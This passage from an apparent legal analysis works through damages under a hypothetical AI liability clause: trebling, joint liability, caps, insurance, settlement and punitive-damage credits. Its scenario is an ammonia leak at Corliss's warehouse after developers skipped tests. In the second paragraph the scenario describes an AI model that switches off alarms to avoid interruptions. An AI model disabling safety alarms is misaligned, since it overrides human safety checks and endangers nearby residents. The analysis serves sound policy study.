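| Birch and Corliss jointly liable for the whole trebled loss, as under ACPERA | 16 | up to 104 | up to 104 | 120 |

The trigger changes the total most. If the victims had to prove a near miss and failed, they would lose $48 million. That trial would be hard to predict. A system that switches off alarms is worrying, and an ammonia leak near homes might have injured more than 50 people. But Birch could argue that the model had only learned to avoid interruptions and had not escaped anyone's control.

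For a single company, joint liability matters more. Corliss owes $24 million under the specimen clause, but under the antitrust rule it could owe up to $104 million, 13 times its share of the original loss, if Birch had no money. Corliss ignored a warning, but a warehouse operator is a strange target for the largest award in a case about two developers that skipped their tests.

Some of the other choices matter only if a particular problem arises. The label in subsection (h), for example, would matter under Virginia's $350,000 cap on punitive damages. If a court treated the extra damages as punitive, the total would fall from $88 million to $40.35 million, almost as far as if the victims had failed to prove the trigger.

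Insurance matters if Birch is a small company with, say, $5 million of its own and a $50 million policy. Under subsection (i), the insurer pays Birch's entire $48 million. If the law allowed insurance only for the original loss, the insurer would pay $16 million and Birch could add its $5 million, so the victims would collect $27 million less.

If Corliss settled early for $10 million, subsection (g) would reduce the remaining claim by Corliss's full $24 million share. Alder and Birch would still owe $64 million between them, and the victims would receive a total of $74 million. If the court instead subtracted only the $10 million settlement, Alder and Birch would owe $78 million.

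Subsection (k) would matter if the jury also awarded $30 million in punitive damages against Birch. Because the multiplier already adds $32 million to Birch's share of the loss, Birch would owe nothing more under the subsection's credit. Without the credit, the total Birch owes would rise from $48 million to $78 million.

Widening the list of plaintiffs could have an even larger effect, because it adds to the sum the court multiplies. If restaurants that missed their deliveries could claim another $20 million, the victims' total would rise from $88 million to $132 million under the same formula.

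The clause would award nothing if a night guard had smelled ammonia and closed a valve before anyone was hurt or any food spoiled, even though Alder and Birch would have skipped the same tests and Corliss would have ignored the same warning. Only a civil penalty or a risk charge would apply in that case.
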